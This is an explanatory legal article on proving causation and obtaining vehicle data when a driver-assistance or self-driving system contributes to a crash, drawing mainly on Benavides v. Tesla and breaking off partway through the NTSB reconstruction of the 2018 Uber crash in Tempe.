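# Proving causation when an AI system is one of several causes of a crash

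## What has to be proved when a crash has several causes

Many cars on sale today can steer, brake and keep their distance from other traffic, and a few carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. A person injured when one of these cars crashes may sue the manufacturer under product liability, the part of civil law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The injured person has to prove that the car had a defect and that the defect was a cause of the injury. Proving that the driving system was running at the time is not enough.

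Causation is hard to prove because a crash rarely has only one cause. On an unlit road, a driver may look down, another vehicle may be stopped where nobody expects it, and the software may fail to brake, all within a few seconds. Each of these is a contributor, meaning any person, system or physical condition that helped cause the harm. Courts assess contributors using a few tests that are much older than driving software. Benavides v. Tesla, a Florida case, has involved nearly all of them.

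### The crash on Card Sound Road

In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent the case to trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts that both sides accepted. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. The two-lane rural road is unlit for most of its length and meets another road at a T intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee had switched on Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control that follows the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. On that kind of road, the cruise control held the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, which overrode the cruise control's limit but left the steering on.

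Then McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car gave no audible warning of them. Its automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when it detects an imminent collision, did not engage. Autopilot shut off with only a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact, which at that speed was some 150 feet away. The car ran through the intersection and hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with serious injuries.

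McGee did not deny his part in the crash. He told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone. Oh my God." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds before reaching it at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

Other agreed facts suggested that the car was also a cause. In the three months McGee had owned it, Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the final drive he had had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let him use it on Card Sound Road. McGee knew that he was responsible for the car, but he also testified that he thought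 of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The two sides disputed whether his foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in 2021, Angulo sued in 2022, and the court joined the cases. The plaintiffs made four claims: that Tesla designed Autopilot defectively, that it failed to warn of the dangers, that this particular car had a manufacturing defect, and that Tesla negligently misrepresented what the system could do. Judge Bloom dismissed the last two before trial. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, and nobody had evidence that McGee's car differed from any other 2019 Model S. The plaintiffs asked her to leave the question open because mistakes in AI software might come to count as manufacturing defects. She refused because a technology being new does not lower a plaintiff's burden of proof. The misrepresentation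 claim failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said.

A Miami jury heard the remaining claims and found for the plaintiffs in August 2025. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The judgment against Tesla came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. During the trial, the plaintiffs also accused Tesla of mishandling the car's data, which Tesla denies.

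In February 2026 Judge Bloom denied Tesla's request to throw out the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The article describes the verdict as the first from a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those states asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day and listed the appeal as pending.

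### Defect

Florida has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff may use either or both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe. A car does not have to be foolproof under either test, and Florida courts have said for decades that a manufacturer is not liable for every accident involving its products.

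Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), which challenges the verdict, lists the three alleged flaws that the plaintiffs presented to the jury. For each flaw, the plaintiffs argued separately how a better design would have prevented the crash.

| Alleged flaw | What a better design would have done | What else had to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for | Refused to engage on Card Sound Road | McGee, steering for himself, watches the road |
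| Weak driver monitoring | Detected that he was not looking, or locked him out for longer after repeated strikeouts | McGee looks up, or drives without Autopilot |
| No warning or braking for the Tahoe | Sounded an alarm or braked once the sensors had detected the obstacles | McGee reacts in time, or the car slows by itself |

The accounts need different evidence. Showing that the car could have braked in time mostly requires evidence about its sensors, software and stopping distance, while showing that McGee would have kept his eyes on the road if Autopilot had refused to engage there requires evidence about how he behaves. Tesla argues that no one can tell from the verdict which account persuaded the jury, and that the court must order a new trial if even one of them lacked sufficient evidence.

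### But-for cause and its limits

A defect matters to the case only if it helped cause the harm. The usual first test is but-for causation, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Applying the test means asking whether the harm would still have happened if that factor had been absent and everything else had been the same. This is a counterfactual question, so nobody can observe the answer directly.

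The but-for test works well when a harm required two failures together. Suppose a driver does not see a stopped truck, a software error keeps the automatic brakes from engaging, and either an alert driver or working brakes would have prevented the collision. The driver's inattention and the software error are both but-for causes, because removing either one would have prevented all of the harm. For the same reason, the test gives no way to divide the blame between them. Juries decide the percentages separately, under the rules of comparative fault.

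The but-for test breaks down when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two cars, one with a human driver and the other driving itself, both run a red light and hit the same pedestrian at the same moment, and each impact alone would have killed her. If either car had stopped, the other would still have killed her. Neither car is therefore a but-for cause, and a court that applied the test strictly would have to conclude that neither caused her death.

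Florida courts avoid that result by switching tests. The legal database Casemine cites Florida cases involving two impacts or multiple gunshot wounds, each enough to kill. In such cases the courts ask whether each contributor was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that it mattered enough to count as a legal cause. Casemine describes this as a narrow exception for independent causes that would each have been sufficient. Where the causes depend on one another, the but-for test still applies.

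In an earlier suit against Tesla, the father of a teenager who died in a crash argued that the car's batteries should have contained a fire retardant. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the claim in March 2025 because there was no evidence that the teenager would have survived with the retardant (Konnath, 2025, *11th Circ. Declines To Disturb Tesla Crash Suit Dismissal*). According to Casemine, the court also explained why the retardant theory did not fit the substantial-factor exception. A plaintiff cannot use that looser test merely because it is hard to prove what would have happened without the defect.

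On the plaintiffs' account, Benavides has the same structure as the stopped-truck example, because the crash needed both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design. Tesla says McGee alone caused it, and that he would have sped through the intersection while looking at the floor even without the alleged flaws. Nobody disputes that McGee was a but-for cause. The question was whether Tesla was one too, and proof of McGee's fault cannot answer that.

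### More likely than not

"Substantial factor" has a second, more ordinary use in Florida, which Judge Bloom's order relied on. Even when there is no question of two sufficient causes, a plaintiff must offer evidence that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in bringing about the injury. The order also includes the but-for requirement, so in practice the plaintiffs had to show that the injury would not have happened without the defect and that the defect's contribution was more than trivial.

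"More likely than not" means a probability above one half. Under that threshold, which the Florida Supreme Court applied in Gooding v. University Hospital Building (1984), the defendant wins if the probabilities are evenly balanced. A mere possibility of causation is not enough to send a case to the jury.

Much of Tesla's defence depended on this distinction. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' two main experts, conceded that McGee could have been distracted and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot. The other, Mary Cummings, conceded that nobody could know for certain whether he would have been holding his phone. Tesla treated these answers as admissions that the causal claim was speculation. But if there was a 30% chance that McGee would have crashed anyway, then he "could have" crashed anyway, and the plaintiffs still easily meet the standard. Judge Bloom reasoned similarly that no design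 change could guarantee that McGee would have left his phone alone, but that the plaintiffs could reach a jury without ruling out with certainty that he would have used it anyway.

The concessions do leave a gap in the evidence. Nobody estimated the chance that McGee would have crashed without Autopilot, and Cummings knew of no study showing that drivers using it look away or reach for dropped objects more often than drivers of ordinary cars. The jurors had to judge for themselves whether the chance of a crash without Autopilot was above or below one half.

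### Proximate and intervening causes

But-for causation alone is too broad a test for liability. The crash would probably not have happened if McGee's employer had kept him ten minutes longer that evening, but no court would hold the employer liable for that. The law therefore also requires a proximate cause, meaning one close and foreseeable enough to justify liability. An injury may have several proximate causes. Judge Bloom relied on a 2018 Florida Supreme Court decision that an act can be a proximate cause of an injury without being "the exclusive or even the primary cause".

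Tesla's main argument, both before and after the trial, was that McGee was the sole proximate cause. Its motion relied on Kroon v. Beech Aircraft, a 1980 decision under Florida law. In that case, a pilot had carried out a careless pre-flight check and misused the instruments, and the court held that the aeroplane's design had not caused the accident. Tesla argued that McGee's carelessness, not the car's design, had likewise caused the crash. In its view, Autopilot at most gave him an opportunity to be careless, and Florida courts do not hold manufacturers liable for that.

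The plaintiffs responded by citing the rule on intervening causes, under which a later act, such as a driver's carelessness, can relieve an earlier contributor of liability only if it was unforeseeable. They argued that McGee's conduct would have had to be "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" to relieve Tesla of liability, and that manufacturers have a duty to guard against foreseeable carelessness.

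Whether McGee's conduct was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. Tesla's lawyers described a driver speeding at night towards a stop sign he passed every week, with his foot on the accelerator and one hand feeling for his phone, which sounds extraordinary. The plaintiffs' lawyers described a driver who stopped watching the road because the car was steering itself, which sounds much less unusual, and safety officials had warned carmakers of exactly that before 2019. Both descriptions are accurate. Foreseeability rarely requires a maker to predict an accident in every detail, which favours the plaintiffs' broader description. But McGee's use of the accelerator is a real difficulty for them, because he was overriding part of the system at the time.

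The failure-to-warn claim had its own causal problem because McGee never read the owner's manual, and in Florida an inadequate warning that went unread ordinarily cannot be the cause of an injury. Judge Bloom let the claim proceed because a warning's location and format can be defective, as well as its wording. The manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings considered it hard to use, so a jury could find that McGee had not read it because of the format Tesla chose. Tesla argued in its motion that the manual could be opened with one touch and that McGee had never read the paper manuals of his other cars.

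### Driver assistance and automated driving

Who or what may have caused a crash depends on what the driving system was built to do. SAE, the engineers' standards body, grades driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching and step in when needed. Autopilot in McGee's car was a Level 2 system. At Levels 3 to 5, called automated driving, the system does the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. A Level 3 car may ask the person to take over. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without help if something goes wrong, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

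A system's operational design domain is the set of roads and circumstances for which it was designed. The parties in Benavides disputed even the definition of the term. The plaintiffs described the domain as a boundary on use and faulted Tesla for not enforcing it. Tesla said that at Level 2, unlike Level 3, the driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on. If Tesla is right, using Autopilot on Card Sound Road was McGee's mistake, but if a maker should build the boundary into the software, the mistake was also Tesla's.

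A Level 2 crash almost always involves two contributors, a driver who should have been watching and a maker whose design may have made watching less likely. Tesla cites the driver's inattention as the cause of the crash, while the plaintiffs attribute that inattention to the design. At Level 4 there is no driver whose attention could lapse, so a passenger looking at a phone has done nothing wrong. The dispute is among the maker, the company running the vehicle, other road users and whoever maintains the car or the road. At Level 3 the person may look away until the car signals them to take over, and the dispute is likely to concern whether the signal came early enough for a human to act on it.

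The SAE level does not settle liability. Both sides in Benavides accepted that the operator of a Level 2 car controls it and is responsible for what happens. Tesla treated this as close to conclusive, but Judge Bloom did not, because McGee's breach of his duty did not make him the only person responsible for the collision.

### Courts and safety investigators

Two federal agencies had examined Autopilot, and their findings appeared throughout the lawsuit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and issues recommendations that it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can require recalls. Both agencies look for changes that would reduce such crashes, while a court decides whether a particular defendant is liable to a particular plaintiff. Federal regulations describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding,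 with no opposing parties and no aim of determining liability.

A safety investigator and a court may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways of sensing whether the driver is engaged. It did not have to show that either measure would probably have saved the driver who died. A monitoring system that prevented three in ten such crashes would be well worth recommending. But a plaintiff suing over one of those crashes, with no other evidence about the driver, would lose, because the system would have had only a 30% chance of preventing it.

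An investigator can also establish what happened without deciding who is liable. When a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding is powerful evidence of what happened, but a court hearing a claim over the crash would still have to ask whether the design was defective in allowing it and whether such a press of the pedal was foreseeable.

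NHTSA's conclusions came closer to the plaintiffs' case. The agency found that the controls on Autopilot's use were too weak given how much control it had over the car, and that its warnings had not adequately kept drivers' attention on the road. Tesla responded with a recall but still did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Because these findings covered many cars and drivers, the plaintiffs had to connect them to McGee's driving on the night of the crash. Cummings tried to do so by testifying that the recall's remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash, because the car would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day. Moore did not base his opinion on the recall.

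## Obtaining the vehicle's records

A plaintiff needs the car's own records to show what the car did in a particular crash. Cars keep several kinds of records, and the manufacturer usually controls those with the most detail about the driving system.

### What the records hold

Most cars have an event data recorder, which constantly overwrites a few basic readings such as speed, braking and accelerator position. A severe enough crash, or one that sets off an airbag, makes the recorder keep the latest readings. A federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 563, sets the format of the data. According to NHTSA, the regulation covers only cars and light trucks whose manufacturers chose to install a recorder, though one safety group says more than 99% of vehicles have one.

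The original 2006 rule required event data recorders to save five seconds of pre-crash data, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, because research had found that five seconds often missed the critical manoeuvres at intersections. Carmakers objected that they would need more memory, and more reserve power to save the data if the crash cut off the electricity. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, kept the new standard but delayed it. A quarter of each large manufacturer's vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all from September 2031.

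In a crash like McGee's, the old standard would miss six of the eleven seconds McGee had to react. At 62 mph a car travels about 91 feet a second, so the old standard's five-second record would begin about 455 feet before the impact, with a reading every 45 feet. The new standard would cover all eleven seconds, with a reading every nine feet.

Neither standard requires the recorder to store what the driving software detected or decided, or even whether it was switched on. The readings may show that a car never braked, but they cannot show whether the software missed the obstacle or detected it and did not respond.

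UN Regulation 157 fills part of this gap in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, and requires a separate storage system for automated driving, which records when certain events occur, such as the driving system switching on or off, a request for the person to take over, the person overriding the system, an emergency manoeuvre or a collision. Each entry also identifies the software version. Investigators can tell from these records whether the person or the system was driving, but not what the sensors had picked up or why a request to take over came when it did. A group from the engineering association IEEE urged NHTSA to require similar storage in American cars, but the 2026 rule did not.

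The manufacturer's own records are the fullest. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), which Judge Bloom wrote three months before the Benavides trial, describes Tesla's. After a crash, the car's Autopilot computer gathers its data into a "snapshot", compresses it and sends it wirelessly to Tesla. Tesla can turn the snapshot into an "augmented video", which marks on the camera footage what the software had detected and what it was about to do. McGee's car also held ordinary logs, including two minutes of radar data from before the crash. Part 563 does not govern such logs, so the manufacturer decides what to record and how long to keep it, and the prospect of lawsuits may give it a reason to record less.

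NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, also requires companies to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated system was on within the 30 seconds before impact. The June 2025 version covers, among others, crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. The company fills in a form, which includes no raw data from the car, and can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and its account of the crash confidential. flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a post on a personal blog hostile to Tesla, counts 476 crashes that Tesla reported for the first half of 2025 and 826 for the first half of 2026. Those totals do not show that the systems became more dangerous, because they are not adjusted for the increase in miles driven with them.

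A plaintiff who wants a jury to hear about other crashes needs more detail than these forms usually provide. In the *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, Judge Bloom told the Benavides plaintiffs to supply eight details about each crash, including the car's model and year, how its Autopilot differed from McGee's, whether Autopilot was on, the type of collision and the alleged defect. A report that omits the software version and the company's account would lack several of these details. She eventually let the jury hear about crashes from an NHTSA report, but only as evidence that Tesla knew of them, and told the jurors not to infer a defect.

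### Who controls them

Injured people who do not own the car, like Benavides Leon and Angulo, start with no right to any of its data. How they can get each record depends on who controls it.

| Record | Who controls it | How an injured person gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | The car's owner or lessee, under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 | With the owner's consent or a court order, an expert reads it using a commercially available tool |
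| Storage under UN Regulation 157 | Whoever has the car, subject to national law on access | By request or court order under that law |
| Manufacturer's logs and video | The manufacturer, and whoever has the car's computers | By demanding them in the lawsuit, or by copying them from the car |
| Standing General Order reports | NHTSA | From NHTSA's public files, apart from the confidential parts |

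In an American lawsuit, the main way to obtain the manufacturer's logs is discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant material the other requests. Discovery depends heavily on the manufacturer searching its own systems properly. In Benavides, Tesla searched and reported that the snapshot did not exist.

### The missing snapshot

Electrek (2025), a news site strongly critical of Tesla's conduct, reports from the trial transcripts that the car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes of the crash. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes what happened next. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service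 centre, a visit that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. They were the media control unit, which runs the central screen, and the Autopilot control unit, which held the snapshot. The technician gave him some data on a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted.

The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the visit.

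The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla produced footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs but said it had no snapshot. Tesla normally finds a snapshot by searching for an identifier for the car's Autopilot computer or for the trip. Neither search found anything, so Tesla concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024, it repeated in court that it had nothing more to produce.

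That August the plaintiffs obtained the two computers, which the Highway Patrol still had. Tesla and the plaintiffs examined them together on 30 October 2024, and Tesla recovered more logs but no snapshot. The plaintiffs' team had a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents, an exact duplicate that can be searched without altering the original. They gave it to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. Working on a laptop, he found the snapshot data within minutes, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. He used the data to make an augmented video that the jury later watched.

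The two sides agree that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers throughout the lawsuit, but they disagree about why Tesla did not hand it over. The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers, that Tesla had steered the police investigator away from it, and that Tesla had tried to overwrite the copy on the car once the plaintiffs had access to it. They noted that Tesla was producing augmented videos in two California cases while saying it could not make one here. Thadani and Siddiqui also report that a Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy.

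Tesla called the failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. It said that its searches had followed its usual method and that it had no reason to try the plaintiffs' untested way of recovering data. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Post that Tesla had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that the snapshot helped Tesla by showing that an attentive driver would have had time to react, so the company would never have hidden it.

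Judge Bloom ruled in April 2025 that she did not have enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. But she found that Tesla had been negligent and that its failure had cost the plaintiffs time and money. The snapshot was useful to Tesla's defence, which is some evidence against a deliberate plan to withhold or destroy it. That evidence is weaker than Smith made it sound, because the video also shows the car detecting the Tahoe and a pedestrian and planning a path straight through them.

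### Preserving and copying the data

The plaintiffs recovered the snapshot only because the police had kept the car's computers for five years. Insurers often sell a wrecked car for scrap within weeks, so an injured person's lawyer has to write early to everyone who may have the car or its data and ask them to preserve both. These include the owner, insurer, towing company, police and manufacturer. If the car's owner will not cooperate, the lawyer may need a court order.

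The next step is to copy the data without starting the car's computers, which could overwrite deleted files. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's reference to it, and the contents remain until something else takes up the space. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the Post that powering up the Autopilot unit would launch automatic processes, including possible software updates, on the storage that held the snapshot. Tesla had proposed powering up the unit to see what it contained. Greentheonly objected, and after long negotiations the two sides agreed on terms for copying the data instead. Making the copy with both sides present also prevents later arguments about who changed what.

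The copy should include the version of the driving software that was running during the crash, because the manufacturer can replace it over the air at any time, and a later version may behave differently when an expert tests it. The version also matters for Judge Bloom's particulars for other crashes, because a plaintiff cannot explain how two versions of Autopilot differed without knowing which ones were involved.

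Investigators then have to check the clocks. An event data recorder measures time back from the impact, a car's computers have their own clocks, and a phone company's records use the network's time. At McGee's speed, an error of one second would put the car 91 feet from its true position. It could also change whether an alert appears to have come before or after he reached for his phone. Investigators usually correct for this by aligning the records on an event that appears in several of them, such as the impact.

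Lawyers also need to ask for the raw log, not just the manufacturer's summary. In the augmented video, the software marks the Tahoe at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. The plaintiffs said the radar log would show that the car had detected the stationary Tahoe from more than 350 feet, almost four seconds away. Both the 170-foot and 350-foot figures could be right, because a radar echo from a stationary object does not mean that the software has identified a vehicle in its path. But an expert who had only the video would not know about the earlier echo and could not ask why the car did not respond to it.

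Raw data can be useless without an explanation of its format. The plaintiffs complained that Tesla had produced some logs in a form they could not search, and the parties also argued before the magistrate judge about a glossary for reading the logs. A request should therefore cover the definitions of the signals, the software needed to read them and the records of what the car transmitted. In this case, the confirmation stored in the car exposed the error in Tesla's search of its servers.

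Copying a car's data without the manufacturer's help may be getting harder. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla had since tightened access to crash data and that he could not have recovered the snapshot from a similar crash today.

### Sanctions for missing evidence

Courts can penalise a party that destroys or withholds evidence, but the penalties that would decide a case are hard to obtain. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2021) defined spoliation as destroying evidence or altering it significantly. In federal courts, Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets different tests for disobeying an order to produce evidence and for losing electronic data.

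The Benavides plaintiffs accused Tesla of disobeying court orders and asked Judge Bloom to enter a default judgment, which would have made Tesla lose without a trial, or at least to treat the car's defect as proved. A default judgment requires a wilful or bad-faith violation, harm to the other side's case, and a finding that no lighter penalty would be enough. Bloom found no bad faith. She also found that the delay had not damaged the plaintiffs' case, because their experts had the snapshot and three months left before trial. She refused to enter a default judgment or to treat the defect as proved, which would have punished Tesla almost as severely, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

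By recovering the snapshot, the plaintiffs therefore lost their strongest argument for a severe penalty. They might have done no better if the data had been permanently lost. A ruling by a U.S. District Court sets out the test for lost electronic data. A party must have had a duty to preserve the data for a lawsuit and failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data must be impossible to restore or replace. If the loss harmed the other side, the court may do only what is necessary to repair that harm. The court may tell the jury to assume that the missing data was unfavourable, or end the case, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data.

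In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona explained that a plaintiff must show intent to be more likely than not, and that a plaintiff who does so need not separately prove harm. Evidence of intent is hard to find. In a case summarised by the law firm Sidley, a company had failed to save a log that nobody could recover. The judge accepted that the company should have kept it but refused to give the jury an adverse instruction, because the company might have overlooked the log while preserving more obvious records. A carmaker with many databases could offer the same explanation, and it would hold the records that might disprove it.

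Another Florida lawsuit against Tesla shows how much misconduct a court may tolerate before ending a case. It concerns a battery fire, not Autopilot, and is in state court under Florida's own rules. The victim's family wanted Tesla's reports on tests of the car's underbody, and Tesla said it had found none. According to Electrek, the court found that Tesla had thousands of pages, and that it had produced 123,000 "virtually useless" pages four days before a hearing on sanctions. In October 2025 the judge found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded his orders and awarded costs. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family later asked for case-ending sanctions. In August 2026, according to flyingpenguin, a special magistrate recommended giving the jury an adverse instruction but letting Tesla keep its right to defend itself.

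### The dispute in front of the jury

The Benavides jury heard about the missing snapshot even though Judge Bloom had refused the severe sanctions. In its motion challenging the verdict, Tesla (2025) calls this the most serious problem with the trial. Three witnesses testified only about the data. The plaintiffs had offered the evidence to support punitive damages, but after the jury heard it, the judge ruled that it was irrelevant to punitive damages. She refused to declare a mistrial or to tell the jury to disregard the evidence. In closing, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects.

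Tesla objects that a company's handling of records after a crash cannot make the car more or less defective or show what caused the crash. Under strict liability, the jury is supposed to judge the product rather than the manufacturer's behaviour. Tesla also cites a press interview in which the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings said she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she was right, the jury punished Tesla for something the judge had ruled could not justify the award.

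The plaintiffs make the familiar legal argument that people hide records they expect to hurt them, so concealment is some evidence of what the records contain. That inference requires deliberate concealment, and by this stage the jury had the snapshot and could see its contents. But Tesla overstates its position when it says the court found that there was no cover-up. Judge Bloom found too little evidence of one, and her ruling set an "exceptionally high" standard for bad faith, whereas jurors in a civil case usually decide what is more likely than not. When she upheld the verdict, she said that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal.

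### The English presumption about computers

A vehicle's log may be inaccurate, but courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone offers evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, called it impractical. The courts then returned to an older presumption that mechanical instruments are in working order.

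The best-known criticism of the presumption that computers work correctly comes from the Post Office scandal. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran its branches, over shortfalls recorded by its Horizon accounting system. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have created such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions in bulk. Critics of the presumption argue that large programs always contain errors, that some errors appear only in rare conditions, and that the person who has to show a fault seldom has the records that would reveal it. In early 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption, but only for criminal trials, and claims over car crashes are civil.

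Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues argued in *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (July 2025) that the presumption could be a serious obstacle in disputes over self-driving cars. Under British law, the insurer is the first to decide whether a car that was driving itself met the standard of a "careful and competent human driver". If the insurer blames the person inside, that person needs the car's data and an expert to interpret it. The law requires cars to record only a narrow set of data, which may not show how the crash happened. The manufacturer may have much more, but if it refuses to share it, the person has to go to court to get it.

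Suppose the car's log records that the person took back control two seconds before the crash, and the person denies it. The court would presume that the log was right, and evidence of a fault would probably be in other logs that the manufacturer holds. The presumption should matter less when everyone accepts the log and the dispute is about how well the car drove, because software can work as its designers intended and still drive worse than a careful person. The EU's new product liability rules let courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, but an English claimant has to rely on ordinary civil procedure and pay for an expert.

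## Reconstructing what happened and who contributed

A court may presume that a car's log is accurate, but even an accurate log covers only part of a crash. Investigators compare it with video, phone records, damage to the vehicles, marks on the road and what people remember. They combine the evidence into one timeline, measured in seconds before and after the impact, and use it to work out who and what contributed. Four crashes between 2018 and 2026 have public records detailed enough to follow this work closely.

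### Merging the records

The most detailed public example is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber gave investigators the driving system's data for the whole trip. The car was a modified Volvo, and Volvo's own recorders had kept 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact. Investigators found that the car's movements matched in the two sets of data. The match supports the accuracy of the data, though less strongly if both systems were reading the same sensors.

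Footage from a camera facing the driver's seat showed where the operator, the employee supervising the car, was looking, and records from video-streaming companies showed what her phone was playing. Tyre impressions on the bumper and scrape marks from the bicycle's rear sprocket helped establish the bicycle's position at impact.

Investigators also used the records to check what the operator told them. She said her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using a tablet on which Uber's operators noted unusual events. The tablet recorded no input from her around the time of the crash. The video showed her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and placing it low in the centre console, and her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip.

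Video can also be misleading. In the footage from the front of the car, the pedestrian emerges from darkness about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it much better lit than it looked in the footage. Police then drove the same car towards an officer who was dressed like the pedestrian and holding a bicycle, and the driver could see her from 637 feet away. That distance is probably an overestimate, because the driver was looking for her and moving at only 5 mph.

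### What "probable cause" means

The NTSB ends an investigation with a short statement of the crash's "probable cause" and the factors that contributed to it. Sometimes it adds factors that made the injuries worse. It also rules out other factors, which in the Tempe crash included the operator's training, operator fatigue and the car's mechanical condition.

These labels do not match the legal tests. A probable cause is not the same as a proximate cause, and a contributing factor may be as much a but-for cause as the probable cause is. Federal law also bars the use of the agency's reports in civil damages suits.

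### Tempe, 2018

Uber's system did all the driving on routes that the company had mapped in advance. The operator had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, and the pedestrian was crossing from the left where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | People |
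|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | The operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object, and assumes she is stationary | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | The pedestrian enters the lane next to the car's |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", finds her partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | |
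| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | The operator looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |

The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

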